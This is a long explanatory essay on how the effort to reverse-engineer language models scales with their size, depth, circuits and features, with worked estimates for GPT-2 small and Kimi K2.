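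A modest increase in the difficulty of each behaviour could greatly increase the total effort. Suppose that the number of behaviours is proportional to parameter count, and that the average effort per behaviour doubles with every tenfold increase in parameters. Total effort would then grow as parameter count to the power of 1.3, rather than in proportion to it. A model with 563 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small would take about 3,800 times the effort instead of 563 times. The doubling is an invented figure, and nobody has measured the real rate.

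Gao and colleagues expect that, even under optimistic assumptions, their method would produce extremely large circuits for complex behaviours in capable models, and that researchers may need AI systems to understand them. They also say capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description. If so, more researcher-years wouldn't produce an explanation of those behaviours that a person could follow.

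## Does effort grow with layers and the ways they combine?

Counting parameters, features or behaviours leaves out the work of finding out how a model's parts combine. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah asks how researchers who could split a very large model into understandable pieces would go on to understand the whole model.

To explain why GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the name it does, a researcher needs to know which of its 144 attention heads read from which, as well as what each head does. In the name-completion circuit, for example, the previous-token heads affect the answer only because the information they copy passes through induction heads and S-inhibition heads to the name-mover heads.

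Since every later layer can read what an earlier one wrote, the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of layers.

### Heads, pairs and paths

The simplest case is a model with L layers of H attention heads each and no feed-forward networks. There are three things to count:

- Heads: L × H.
- Pairs of heads in different layers, where the later head could read from the earlier one: H² × L × (L − 1) ÷ 2.
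- Paths from input to output. At each layer, information either goes through one of the H heads or skips the layer, which makes 1 + H options. With L layers, there are (1 + H)^L paths.

The table compares GPT-2 small with GPT-3, which has 96 layers of 96 heads and about 1,400 times as many parameters. It omits the feed-forward networks in both models. The rows for three and four heads give the number of ways to choose a chain of that many heads, each in a later layer than the one before.

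| | GPT-2 small | GPT-3 | Exponent on parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heads | 144 | 9,216 | 0.57 |
| Pairs | 9,504 | 42 million | 1.16 |
| Chains of three | 380,000 | 126 billion | 1.75 |
| Chains of four | 10 million | 282 trillion | 2.36 |
| All paths | 2 × 10^13 | 5 × 10^190 | no fixed value |

The last row has no fixed exponent because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, as the number of on/off patterns did in tiny recurrent networks.

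Nobody would examine every path, since GPT-2 small alone would take over three million researcher-years at one path per second. It would also be pointless, because all those paths reuse the same 9,504 pairs of heads. A description of the pairs can cover every path without listing each one. About three-quarters of the paths go through 11 or 12 heads in a row, while the main chain in the name-completion circuit has four.

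Even the full count of paths is incomplete, because it treats attention patterns as fixed, while in a real model earlier heads also influence where later heads attend. Feed-forward networks complicate the count further, since a neuron's response to two inputs together isn't the sum of its responses to each. *The Residual Expansion*, a post on LessWrong, describes a way to write a full transformer as a sum of paths anyway, and suggests that a circuit might be a small number of them.

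In the table, each extra step in a chain adds about 0.6 to the exponent. An extrapolation based on combinations therefore depends on how many steps models chain together and how many of the possible chains they use.

### How few connections a task needs

For a single task, the answer seems to be very few. The best-known evidence comes from ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery), an algorithm that searches for circuits automatically. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) compares it to pulling cables out of a tangled web until only the ones the task needs are left. It works like this:

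1. Draw the model as a graph, with an arrow wherever one component can read another's output. GPT-2 small has 32,491 arrows, because each head has three separate inputs and can read from everything in the layers before it.
2. Start at the output and work backwards.
3. For each arrow, replace the information it carries with what it would carry on a different prompt.
4. Check how much the model's predictions change. If the change is below a chosen threshold, remove the arrow for good.
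5. Continue until reaching the input tokens. The remaining arrows are the circuit.

Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran ACDC on tasks that researchers had already studied by hand. On the task of choosing a later year, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's connections, or about 0.2%, all of which earlier researchers had found manually. Across the tasks, it recovered most of the known circuits. They say only that ACDC automates part of the work. A person still has to choose the behaviour, the prompts and the measure of success, and then work out what the remaining components do.

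A model with GPT-3's layout would have about 128 million arrows, 3,900 times as many as GPT-2 small. Each test would also take about 1,400 times as much computation, so running ACDC would take over five million times as much. Newer methods, such as the one Tigges and colleagues used on Pythia, avoid most of this computation by estimating the importance of all the arrows at once.

For human effort, what matters is how many arrows are left at the end. There seems to be no published count for an ordinary model of GPT-3's size, but there are a few ways to guess:

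| Assumption | Arrows left for one task |
| --- | --- |
| The share stays at 0.2% | 268,000 |
| Arrows grow as the square of the number of important heads | 14,500 |
| Arrows grow in proportion to the number of important heads | 1,000 |

The last two rows use the rough exponent of 0.37 from the comparison between GPT-2 small and Chinchilla. A team could work through 1,000 arrows, but probably not 268,000. The first row looks too pessimistic, because in that comparison the number of important heads grew much more slowly than the total number. But both tasks were simple, and a hard task could use far more of the model.

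### Why nobody can guarantee the smallest circuit

ACDC tests arrows one at a time, so its results can be misleading when a model has redundant parts. If either of two heads is enough for a task, ACDC removes whichever it tests first, because the other still does the job, and then has to keep the other. GPT-2 small has this kind of redundancy in its backup name-mover heads.

Finding every such pair of arrows would take 528 million tests, and finding every group of three would take 5.7 trillion. The number of possible circuits is 2^32,491, which has 9,781 digits. No computer could check them all, so any practical method has to take shortcuts.

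In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham studied whether any shortcut for finding circuits could always work. They proved that many versions of the problem are intractable even for plain feed-forward networks, and that accepting an approximate answer often doesn't help. Their proofs assume, as most results of this kind do, that certain famous problems have no fast solution, which almost all computer scientists believe. They also identified more modest questions about circuits that computers can answer efficiently.

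These results mean that no fast method can find the smallest circuit in every network, but they don't show that finding it is hard in the networks people train. Crew scheduling is also intractable in general, yet airlines do it every day, because real cases are usually easier than the worst ones and a slightly imperfect schedule is good enough.

The results don't provide an exponent for human effort either, because they are about computing time, and a researcher can often learn what a model is doing from a circuit with a few unnecessary arrows. They matter more to someone who wants a guarantee, for example that no other part of the model can produce a certain dangerous output, and who therefore can't assume that more computing power will eventually be enough.

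### Features that span several layers

Counting connections layer by layer also assumes that each feature belongs to one layer. But nothing in particular about training keeps a feature in one layer, so several layers can each contribute part of it. Templeton and colleagues call this cross-layer superposition, and it is one reason they trained their dictionaries on the running total that passes between layers instead of on the output of one feed-forward network. The running total includes everything that earlier layers have added, so a feature built up in stages is more likely to appear there whole.

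Separate dictionaries for each layer don't help much with tracing connections between layers. Suppose four layers jointly build a feature for Texas, and four later layers jointly build one for Austin. The dictionaries would show eight features and 16 connections between them, but a person would want to see two features and one connection.

Researchers have developed two kinds of dictionary to deal with this. A crosscoder trains on several layers at once and gives each feature a separate direction in each layer, so the four Texas features become one. A cross-layer transcoder, which was used to build the attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, reads a feature at one layer and can write its effects to all later layers.

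Both can make the map much smaller, though cross-layer transcoders take a lot of compute to train for large models. They can also oversimplify. If the model passes information through three layers in turn and the transcoder jumps straight to the end, the map is easier to read but leaves out steps the model takes.

### Connections that do no useful work

Superposition also makes connections hard to count. A researcher can estimate how strongly one feature influences another by comparing the direction the first writes with the direction the second reads. Because these directions overlap slightly, almost every pair of features seems connected. Researchers call the accidental connections interference weights.

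Most connections between features are tiny, but a large dictionary has so many pairs of features that some look strong by chance. In a model with a width of 8,192, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.011. An overlap at least five times as large is very unlikely for any given pair, but in a dictionary of 12 million features, each feature has about seven of them by chance, before counting any useful connections.

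One remedy is to weight each connection by how often its two features are active together. An accidental connection between a feature for Texas law and one for Portuguese recipes then almost disappears, because the two rarely occur together. This works less well for rare features. If two unrelated features are each active once in 12 million tokens, they will be active together about once in 144 trillion tokens, far more text than researchers can run through a model. Researchers who never see two features together can reasonably ignore the connection for ordinary use, but someone might still write a prompt that activates both.

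Interference is a good reason not to assume that effort grows with the number of feature pairs. A 70-billion-parameter model with 500 million features has about 1.25 × 10^17 pairs, but by the earlier estimate, its parameters can hold at most 7.7 billion connections that follow no pattern. So at most about one pair in 16 million can have a useful connection of its own. Pairs grow with the square of the number of features, while the room for useful connections grows only about as fast as the parameter count, so an estimate with an exponent of 2 would mostly count accidental connections.

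Gaps in the dictionaries are a more serious problem. Olah argues in *Circuits Updates* that Claude has information about individual coffee shops and street intersections in San Francisco, while a dictionary with 13 million features covers only some of the neighbourhoods. He takes this to suggest that the model has at least 100 times as many features. If a dictionary has 1% of a model's features, it has both ends of only about one connection in 10,000, and all three features of about one three-feature chain in a million. Common features probably have more than their share of the important connections, so the real coverage is likely to be better, but an incomplete dictionary still does more damage to a map of connections than to a list of features.

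### Do deeper models take more steps?

A 96-layer model could in principle chain eight times as many steps as a 12-layer one. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have tried to determine whether it does.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B and measured how much this changed what the later layers did. Skipping a layer in the first half had a large effect, while skipping one in the second half changed the later layers much less and had almost no effect on later tokens. The second half still mattered for the current prediction, but it seemed to adjust the probabilities of the next word rather than produce results for other layers to build on.

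They also found that the model used no more of its depth for questions that need more reasoning steps, or for harder maths problems. Finally, they tried to predict the activations of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same relative position, such as the middle of each model, matched best. This suggests that the larger model spreads much the same computation over more layers. If so, explaining its 48 layers might take little more work than explaining the smaller model's 28.

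*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) applies similar methods to more sizes of Qwen. One of its measures treats layers as effective up to the point where the model switches from mostly erasing information to mostly reinforcing what is already there. The table gives the results for the chat versions on school-level maths problems.

| Parameters | Layers | Effective layers | Share |
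| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 20 | 75% |
| 7 billion | 28 | 20 | 75% |
| 14 billion | 48 | 32 | 69% |
| 32 billion | 64 | 46 | 73% |

From the smallest model to the largest, parameters grow about 21-fold and effective layers 2.3-fold, so effective layers grow roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.27. Hu and colleagues warn that their measures are fairly simple and somewhat unstable. Two other measures, based on when the model's prediction settles, give a higher share of effective layers, and that share rises slightly with model size.

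Even the effective layers may not each be a separate step. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) tracked how each layer changes the running total in a small Pythia model. For 99.6% of tokens, the middle layers all changed it by a similar amount. In deeper models, each change was smaller. They also fitted a formula to about 200 training runs and found that the error due to limited depth is roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers. They conclude that most layers act like separate estimates of the same quantity that are averaged together, so adding layers makes the result more accurate without adding new steps. If this is right, features that span several layers should be common, and a researcher could explain many layers together.

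But an average over all tokens is weak evidence about rare, difficult ones. Most words in ordinary text don't need a chain of reasoning, so a model that uses its depth for composition only occasionally could still produce this average.

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* They gave models short family stories, such as one in which Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth, and asked for Elizabeth's relation to Michael in one word. In most of the smaller models, the right answer started to emerge at the same layer however long the chain of relations was. In several of the largest models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, it emerged a few layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Models also generally used more layers to combine information from different words when the chain was longer. Curth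 and colleagues call the evidence for these pretrained models limited, but they found stronger evidence in models they trained further on the task. Depth may therefore start to matter more as models improve, in which case an extrapolation from smaller models would be too low.

### Newer models chain more steps in their heads

Tests of what models can do without writing out their reasoning support this. These tests usually ask questions that combine several facts, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt reports that GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of two-step questions and 3.9% of three-step ones, while Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% and 34%. Every model did little or no better than guessing on four-step questions.

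OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seems to go further. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without…* (2026), Subramani describes an informal test using nested questions. The shortest asks which element's atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after. The longer ones identify Belgrade less and less directly.

| Starting point | Steps | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
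| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The last capital on the Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| The river that flows through Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| The river through Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20% | 0% |

The models may have skipped some of the steps, just as Haiku has a direct path from Dallas to Austin. But they are unlikely to have a shortcut for every question, and Subramani made up many of the questions for the test. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found a steadier trend. It measures how long a person would need for tasks that a model completes successfully 50% of the time without written reasoning. That time doubled about every 373 days and reached about three minutes with GPT-5.5. According to Subramani, early indications put Astra at 30 minutes.

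This is hard to reconcile with the claim that models don't compose steps, but Csordás and colleagues studied older, smaller models that were probably bad at such questions. Their results are good evidence about Llama 3.1 but much weaker evidence about a frontier model in late 2026.

If chains get longer as models grow, the number of possible chains grows faster than the earlier table shows for chains of three or four heads. Going from two-step chains in GPT-2 small to four-step chains in a model with GPT-3's layout multiplies the count by 30 billion, equivalent to growth with the 3.3 power of parameter count. Effort need not grow nearly this fast, because a researcher explaining one answer follows only the chain that produced it. A four-step chain has three links between its parts, however many other chains the model could have used. The larger count matters for explaining the whole model,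 because it makes unseen chains harder to rule out.

### Layers that run more than once

Counting layers can also be misleading, as it is for Astra. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…*, reports that part of the model is a looped transformer, in which information goes through the same block of layers several times before the model writes anything. A 60-layer block that runs twice can take as many successive steps as 120 ordinary layers, with half the parameters.

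Looping gives researchers fewer distinct parts to study, but the same part may do different jobs on different passes. Subramani suggests that looping helps with chains of facts because the model can look up one fact in its early layers, then return to those layers to look up the next. An ordinary model that works out an intermediate answer in a late layer can't go back, and the remaining layers may not store the next fact.

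For models like this, the longest sequence of operations is a better measure of depth than the number of layers. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose counting the operations that must happen one after another between pieces of readable text. Adding four numbers counts as two operations, for example, because a computer can add two pairs at the same time and then add the results. They calculate that Google's Gemma 3 has a depth of at most 4,490 with 1 billion parameters and at most 11,662 with 27 billion. This upper bound grows 2.6 times as the parameters grow 27 times, so it scales with parameter count to the power of about 0.29, close to the exponent for effective layers in Qwen.

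*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) refines the measure and finds that it closely follows the number of layers in most open-weight models. Opaque serial depth is no higher than 17,000 in any of these models, and it has grown slowly in recent years. The paper quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. So hidden reasoning can improve greatly with only a modest increase in depth, and depth alone is not a reliable guide to how many steps a model chains together.

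### Steps across tokens

Developers have mostly added depth by having models write out their reasoning, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain why this adds so much. While an ordinary transformer processes a token, information can move only from earlier layers to later ones. Each token the model writes goes back in at the first layer, so a result from the last layer becomes available to all the others. A 64-layer model that writes 5,000 tokens can therefore pass information through up to 320,000 layers in a row, though its layer count stays at 64 however much it writes.

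Hu and colleagues found that models trained to reason at length use no more of their layers per token than the models they were built from. Their better results seem to come from generating more tokens.

This extra depth needn't be hard to explain. If the written reasoning states each intermediate result correctly, a researcher can analyze each step separately, starting from the previous result, and effort grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text. Explaining 5,000 tokens then takes at most 5,000 times the effort of explaining one. Otherwise, the researcher would have to trace influences through the whole sequence.

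But text can be readable without revealing what the model is doing. When Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question, Gemini 3 Pro's score on three-step questions rose from 18% to 34%, although it still had to answer immediately. The numbers contain no reasoning about the question, so the model must have used the extra tokens for computation that doesn't appear in the text. Sheffield and colleagues also note that their measure counts written reasoning as readable even if training garbles it, because they want developers to be able to calculate the depth in advance.

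Some proposed designs would remove the stopping points by feeding a model's internal activations back in instead of words. If each pass has a depth of 10,000 and the model takes 5,000 such steps, the total depth is 50 million, about 3,000 times the highest figure for any open-weight model that reasons in text. The number of layers and parameters could stay the same.

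## How far apart are the estimates when computed side by side?

Computing most of the scaling variables for the same two models shows how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of variable alone. GPT-2 small is the obvious small model. Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, is a suitable large one. Developers have since released larger open-weight models, but the technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) gives every figure the calculation needs, including the amount of training data.

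| | GPT-2 small | Kimi K2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total parameters | 124 million | 1.04 trillion |
| Parameters active per token | 124 million | 32.6 billion |
| Layers | 12 | 61 |
| Attention heads per layer | 12 | 64 |
| Width | 768 | 7,168 |
| Experts per layer | none | 384, plus one shared |
| Training tokens | unpublished | 15.5 trillion |

For each token, K2's router picks eight of the 384 experts in a layer, and the shared expert always runs. One of the 61 layers has an ordinary feed-forward network instead of experts.

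The base effort here is 100 researcher-years for GPT-2 small, which is a stipulation and not a measurement.

### The missing figure for training compute

Most of the ratios follow directly from the table, but training compute takes an extra step. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) puts it at about six operations per parameter per training token, two for predicting the next token and four for working out how to adjust the parameters. For a mixture of experts, only the active parameters count, as in *UberWeb* (2026), which uses the same rule to compare recent models. K2's training therefore took about 6 × 32.6 billion × 15.5 trillion, or 3 × 10^24, operations.

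OpenAI never published how many tokens it trained GPT-2 small on, but it did say that the training text, WebText, came to 40 gigabytes. Thomas (2026), in *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, assumes four bytes per token and gets 10 billion tokens. Using figures from someone else's report, he also calculates that OpenAI may have gone through the text about 42 times, though he calls these numbers "shaky". K2's training compute would be 406,000 times GPT-2 small's if OpenAI went through the text once, and 9,700 times if it did so 42 times.

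Even the size of one pass is uncertain. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) estimates it by comparing WebText with GPT-3's training data, which had 400 billion tokens in 570 gigabytes. At that rate, WebText has 28 billion tokens, and one pass gives a ratio of 145,000. Ten billion tokens is a reasonable low figure, since Andrej Karpathy also used that many to train a GPT-2 small from scratch in 2024 (Willison, *28th May 2024*, 2024).

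### Nine estimates from the same base

The table uses an exponent of 1 throughout. The last column gives the exponent on total parameters that would produce the same estimate.

| Scaling variable | Ratio | Researcher-years | Equivalent exponent on total parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total parameters | 8,357 | 836,000 | 1 |
| Active parameters | 262 | 26,000 | 0.62 |
| Training compute, if GPT-2 small saw its data 42 times | 9,700 | 970,000 | 1.02 |
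| Training compute, if it saw its data once | 406,000 | 41 million | 1.43 |
| Features, by width squared | 87 | 8,700 | 0.49 |
| Features, by parameters ÷ width | 895 | 90,000 | 0.75 |
| Layers | 5.1 | 510 | 0.18 |
| Pairs of attention heads | 789 | 79,000 | 0.74 |
| Pairs of components, with each expert as one component | 32,000 | 3.2 million | 1.15 |

The lowest estimate is 510 researcher-years and the highest is 41 million, about 80,000 times as much. A team of 200 could finish the work in under three years if the lowest estimate is right, but would need about 200,000 years if the highest is.

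Every row has a known weakness. In the rows for total parameters and training compute, very different kinds of structure count as equally hard to explain ("Does effort grow with parameter count or training cost?"). The feature rows depend on formulas that may not give the true count ("How many features does a large model have?"). The layer row leaves out everything that happens within a layer, and the pair rows include many pairs that do nothing useful together ("Does effort grow with layers and the ways they combine?").

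The table omits the number of paths from input to output, because the paths all reuse the same pairs of heads. K2 has about 10^97 times as many paths through its attention heads as GPT-2 small, so extrapolating by path count would give a meaningless estimate of 10^99 researcher-years.

The table has no row for behaviours because nobody has counted them in either model. If the quantization model is right, their number is proportional to total parameters, so the estimate in the first row also applies to them ("Does effort grow with the number of distinct behaviours?").

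### The estimates depend on design choices

Some of these ratios change when developers reduce the computation needed to run a model, whether or not the model becomes easier to understand. K2's design closely follows that of the earlier DeepSeek-V3. K2 has 54% more parameters in total and the same number of layers, but 13% fewer active parameters. It also has half as many attention heads per layer, so it has a quarter as many pairs of heads. If effort scales with the number of pairs, DeepSeek-V3 would take 315,000 researcher-years and K2, the larger model, would take 79,000.

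Moonshot halved the number of heads because processing long texts takes more computation with extra heads. In its tests, doubling the heads reduced the model's prediction error by only 0.5–1.2%. Those extra heads seem unlikely to quadruple the work of explaining the model.

Two larger models from 2026 show a similar problem with width. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Kimi K3, Moonshot's successor to K2, has 2.8 trillion and was the largest open-weight release when *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) discussed it that summer. DeepSeek's report and the *Kimi K3* model card both give a width of 7,168, the same as K2's.

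| Researcher-years, by scaling variable | Kimi K2 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Kimi K3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total parameters | 836,000 | 1.3 million | 2.3 million |
| Active parameters | 26,000 | 39,000 | 84,000 |
| Features, by width squared | 8,700 | 8,700 | 8,700 |
| Layers | 510 | 510 | 780 |

Measured by width squared, K3 is no harder to explain than K2, although it has 2.7 times as many parameters. Developers can enlarge a mixture-of-experts model by adding experts without making it wider, so the formula probably misses much of what the extra experts learn. For models of this kind, 8,700 looks more like a low estimate than a central one.

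### Changing the exponent

The exponent matters most for variables with a large ratio. With total parameters, an exponent of 0.5 gives 91 times the base, an exponent of 1 gives 8,357 times, and an exponent of 2 gives 70 million times.

| Researcher-years | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 1 | Exponent 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total parameters | 9,100 | 836,000 | 7 billion |
| Features, by width squared | 930 | 8,700 | 760,000 |
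| Layers | 230 | 510 | 2,600 |

Seven billion researcher-years is a year of full-time work from most of the people on Earth. When size is measured in layers, raising the exponent from 0.5 to 2 multiplies the estimate by only 11.

If the extrapolation uses total parameters, each 0.1 added to the exponent multiplies the estimate by about 2.5. With all other assumptions the same, an exponent of 1.2 gives an estimate 37 times as large as an exponent of 0.8.

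It would be a mistake to choose the variable and the exponent independently. Width squared with an exponent of 1 gives almost the same answer as total parameters with an exponent of 0.5. Squaring the high figure for training compute is equivalent to raising total parameters to an exponent of almost 2.9, which few people would defend if they saw it in that form.

### Changing the base and the unit cost

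The base estimate for GPT-2 small implies an amount of work per unit of size. If reverse-engineering the model takes 100 researcher-years, or 200,000 hours, that is about six seconds per parameter, 21 hours per pair of heads, or 8.3 researcher-years per layer. Dividing its parameters by its width gives an estimate of 162,000 features, or about 74 minutes per feature.

Raising the effort per unit tenfold in both models therefore raises the base tenfold, and counting both changes would count the same increase twice. The effort per unit is a separate input only if it differs between the models, for example because a feature in K2 takes ten times as long to explain as one in GPT-2 small.

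The next table starts from the estimate of 836,000 and varies one input at a time.

| Input | Range | Researcher-years | Highest ÷ lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base effort | 10 to 1,000 | 84,000 to 8.4 million | 100 |
| Unit cost in K2, relative to GPT-2 small | 0.1 to 10 | 84,000 to 8.4 million | 100 |
| Exponent, narrow range | 0.5 to 1 | 9,100 to 836,000 | 91 |
| Exponent, wide range | 0.5 to 2 | 9,100 to 7 billion | 764,000 |
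| Scaling variable, exponent 1 | layers to training compute | 510 to 41 million | 80,000 |

If an exponent of 2 is a serious possibility, the exponent affects the estimate most. For someone who rules out anything above 1, the choice of variable matters most, followed by the base (the hours spent on GPT-2 small) and then, slightly behind, the exponent. In both cases, evidence on how effort grows would help more than a better estimate of the base. Measuring the base to within a factor of two would still leave the estimates for K2 spread over a factor of tens of thousands.

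### From researcher-years to calendar time

The best available count of people working on reverse engineering is Shallow Review's 100–200 full-time equivalents. Adding up the staff of organisations that focus on interpretability gives a similar figure, about 120 in 2025, but leaves out many academics.

Lee and Arcuschin Moreno give a higher figure in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, reporting that over 600 people attended a workshop on the subject at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine learning conference. Many were presumably students or visitors from other fields, and some researchers didn't attend, so 600 is only a rough check.

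The table converts two of the estimates for K2 into calendar time, assuming that everyone works on K2 and nothing else.

| | Width squared (8,700 researcher-years) | Total parameters (836,000 researcher-years) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 people | 87 years | 8,400 years |
| 200 people | 44 years | 4,200 years |
| 600 people | 15 years | 1,400 years |
| 200 people at first, growing 20% a year | 12 years | 36 years |
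| 200 people, with AI doing 99% of the work | 5 months | 42 years |

Growth of 20% a year is close to the recent rate for technical AI safety research as a whole. At that rate, the larger job looks much more manageable, but the field would need about 150,000 people by the end of the 36 years. K2 would be long out of use by then, and probably even after 12 years, since Kimi K3 came out only a year after K2.

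If AI systems do 99% of the work and people do only the remaining 1%, checking the results, human effort falls a hundredfold. The estimate based on total parameters drops to about 8,400 researcher-years, close to what an exponent of 0.5 gives without AI help. Automation on this scale could therefore change the estimate about as much as lowering the disputed exponent from 1 to 0.5.

The hundredfold saving assumes that checking is very quick. If people do 1% of the work and check the rest, and checking takes a tenth as long as doing the work, human effort falls only to 10.9% of the original. With 200 people, the smaller job then takes about five years and the larger one about 460. Having AI do 99.9% of the work instead of 99% would hardly change this, because checking would still take up almost all the human time.

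The AI's share of the work would also cost money. In the larger estimate, that share is 827,000 researcher-years. If AI systems could do a researcher-year's work for $1,000, a price chosen only for illustration, it would cost $827 million, which a large AI company could pay.

Both conversions also assume that the work can be divided and that people or AI systems know how to do it. ARC's 432-parameter network remains unexplained, apparently because researchers lack a method rather than time. If the same is true of K2, dividing researcher-years by the number of researchers gives a poor estimate of when the work would be finished.

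### Which rows rest on measurements?

Most of the ratios use sizes that are known exactly or nearly so. Developers published the total and active parameters, layers, heads and experts, and anyone can check these figures for an open-weight model. The pair rows are calculated from the same figures, but they depend on whether an expert is counted as one component. The training compute ratio is less certain because K2's token count is published but GPT-2 small's is a guess.

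Both feature rows use published widths, but instead of counting features in either model, they assume that features grow with width squared or with parameters divided by width. Counting neurons avoids this assumption. K2 has about 47 million neurons in its experts, 1,283 times as many as GPT-2 small, which gives 128,000 researcher-years at an exponent of 1. That is within a factor of two of the 90,000 from parameters divided by width, but 15 times the 8,700 from width squared.

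How effort grows matters most to the estimates, but no row is based on a measurement of it. The closest measurements are the exponents of 0.24 to 0.66 for the number of neurons needed per token. If the effort to explain a whole model followed those exponents, K2 would take between 870 and 39,000 researcher-years. But the exponents are better evidence about effort per output than about effort per model.

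### How to report an estimate

A useful estimate includes the scaling variable, the exponent, the standard of understanding and the range. It should also include the base, so that readers who prefer a different base can rescale the result.

The standard is the easiest of these to forget, and it can change the answer as much as the base does. By parameters ÷ width, K2 has about 145 million features. At the rate given earlier, having the agent DAFI describe them all would cost about $110 million, which would pay for 440 researcher-years at Shah's $250,000 each. The table gives 90,000 researcher-years for the same features because it assumes 74 minutes of human work on each. The lower figure covers only descriptions of the features, not an explanation of how they produce the model's outputs. The base has to meet the same standard as the estimate, so hours spent labelling GPT-2 small's features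 can't serve as the base for a complete explanation of K2.

For example, a report on K2 might read:

Explaining how Kimi K2 produces its outputs on any input would take about 836,000 researcher-years, assuming that the same explanation of GPT-2 small would take 100 and that effort is proportional to total parameters. If GPT-2 small would take between 10 and 1,000 researcher-years, and effort scales with total parameters raised to a power between 0.5 and 1, the estimate for Kimi K2 ranges from 900 to 8.4 million researcher-years.

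Even this wide range is too narrow for someone who thinks the exponent could be above 1 or that K2's parts are much harder to explain than GPT-2 small's. Because the assumptions are stated, a reader can see this and adjust the range. Someone who reads only "about 9,000 researcher-years" can't tell whether it comes from counting features by width squared, from an exponent of 0.5 on total parameters, or from assuming that AI will do 99% of the work.
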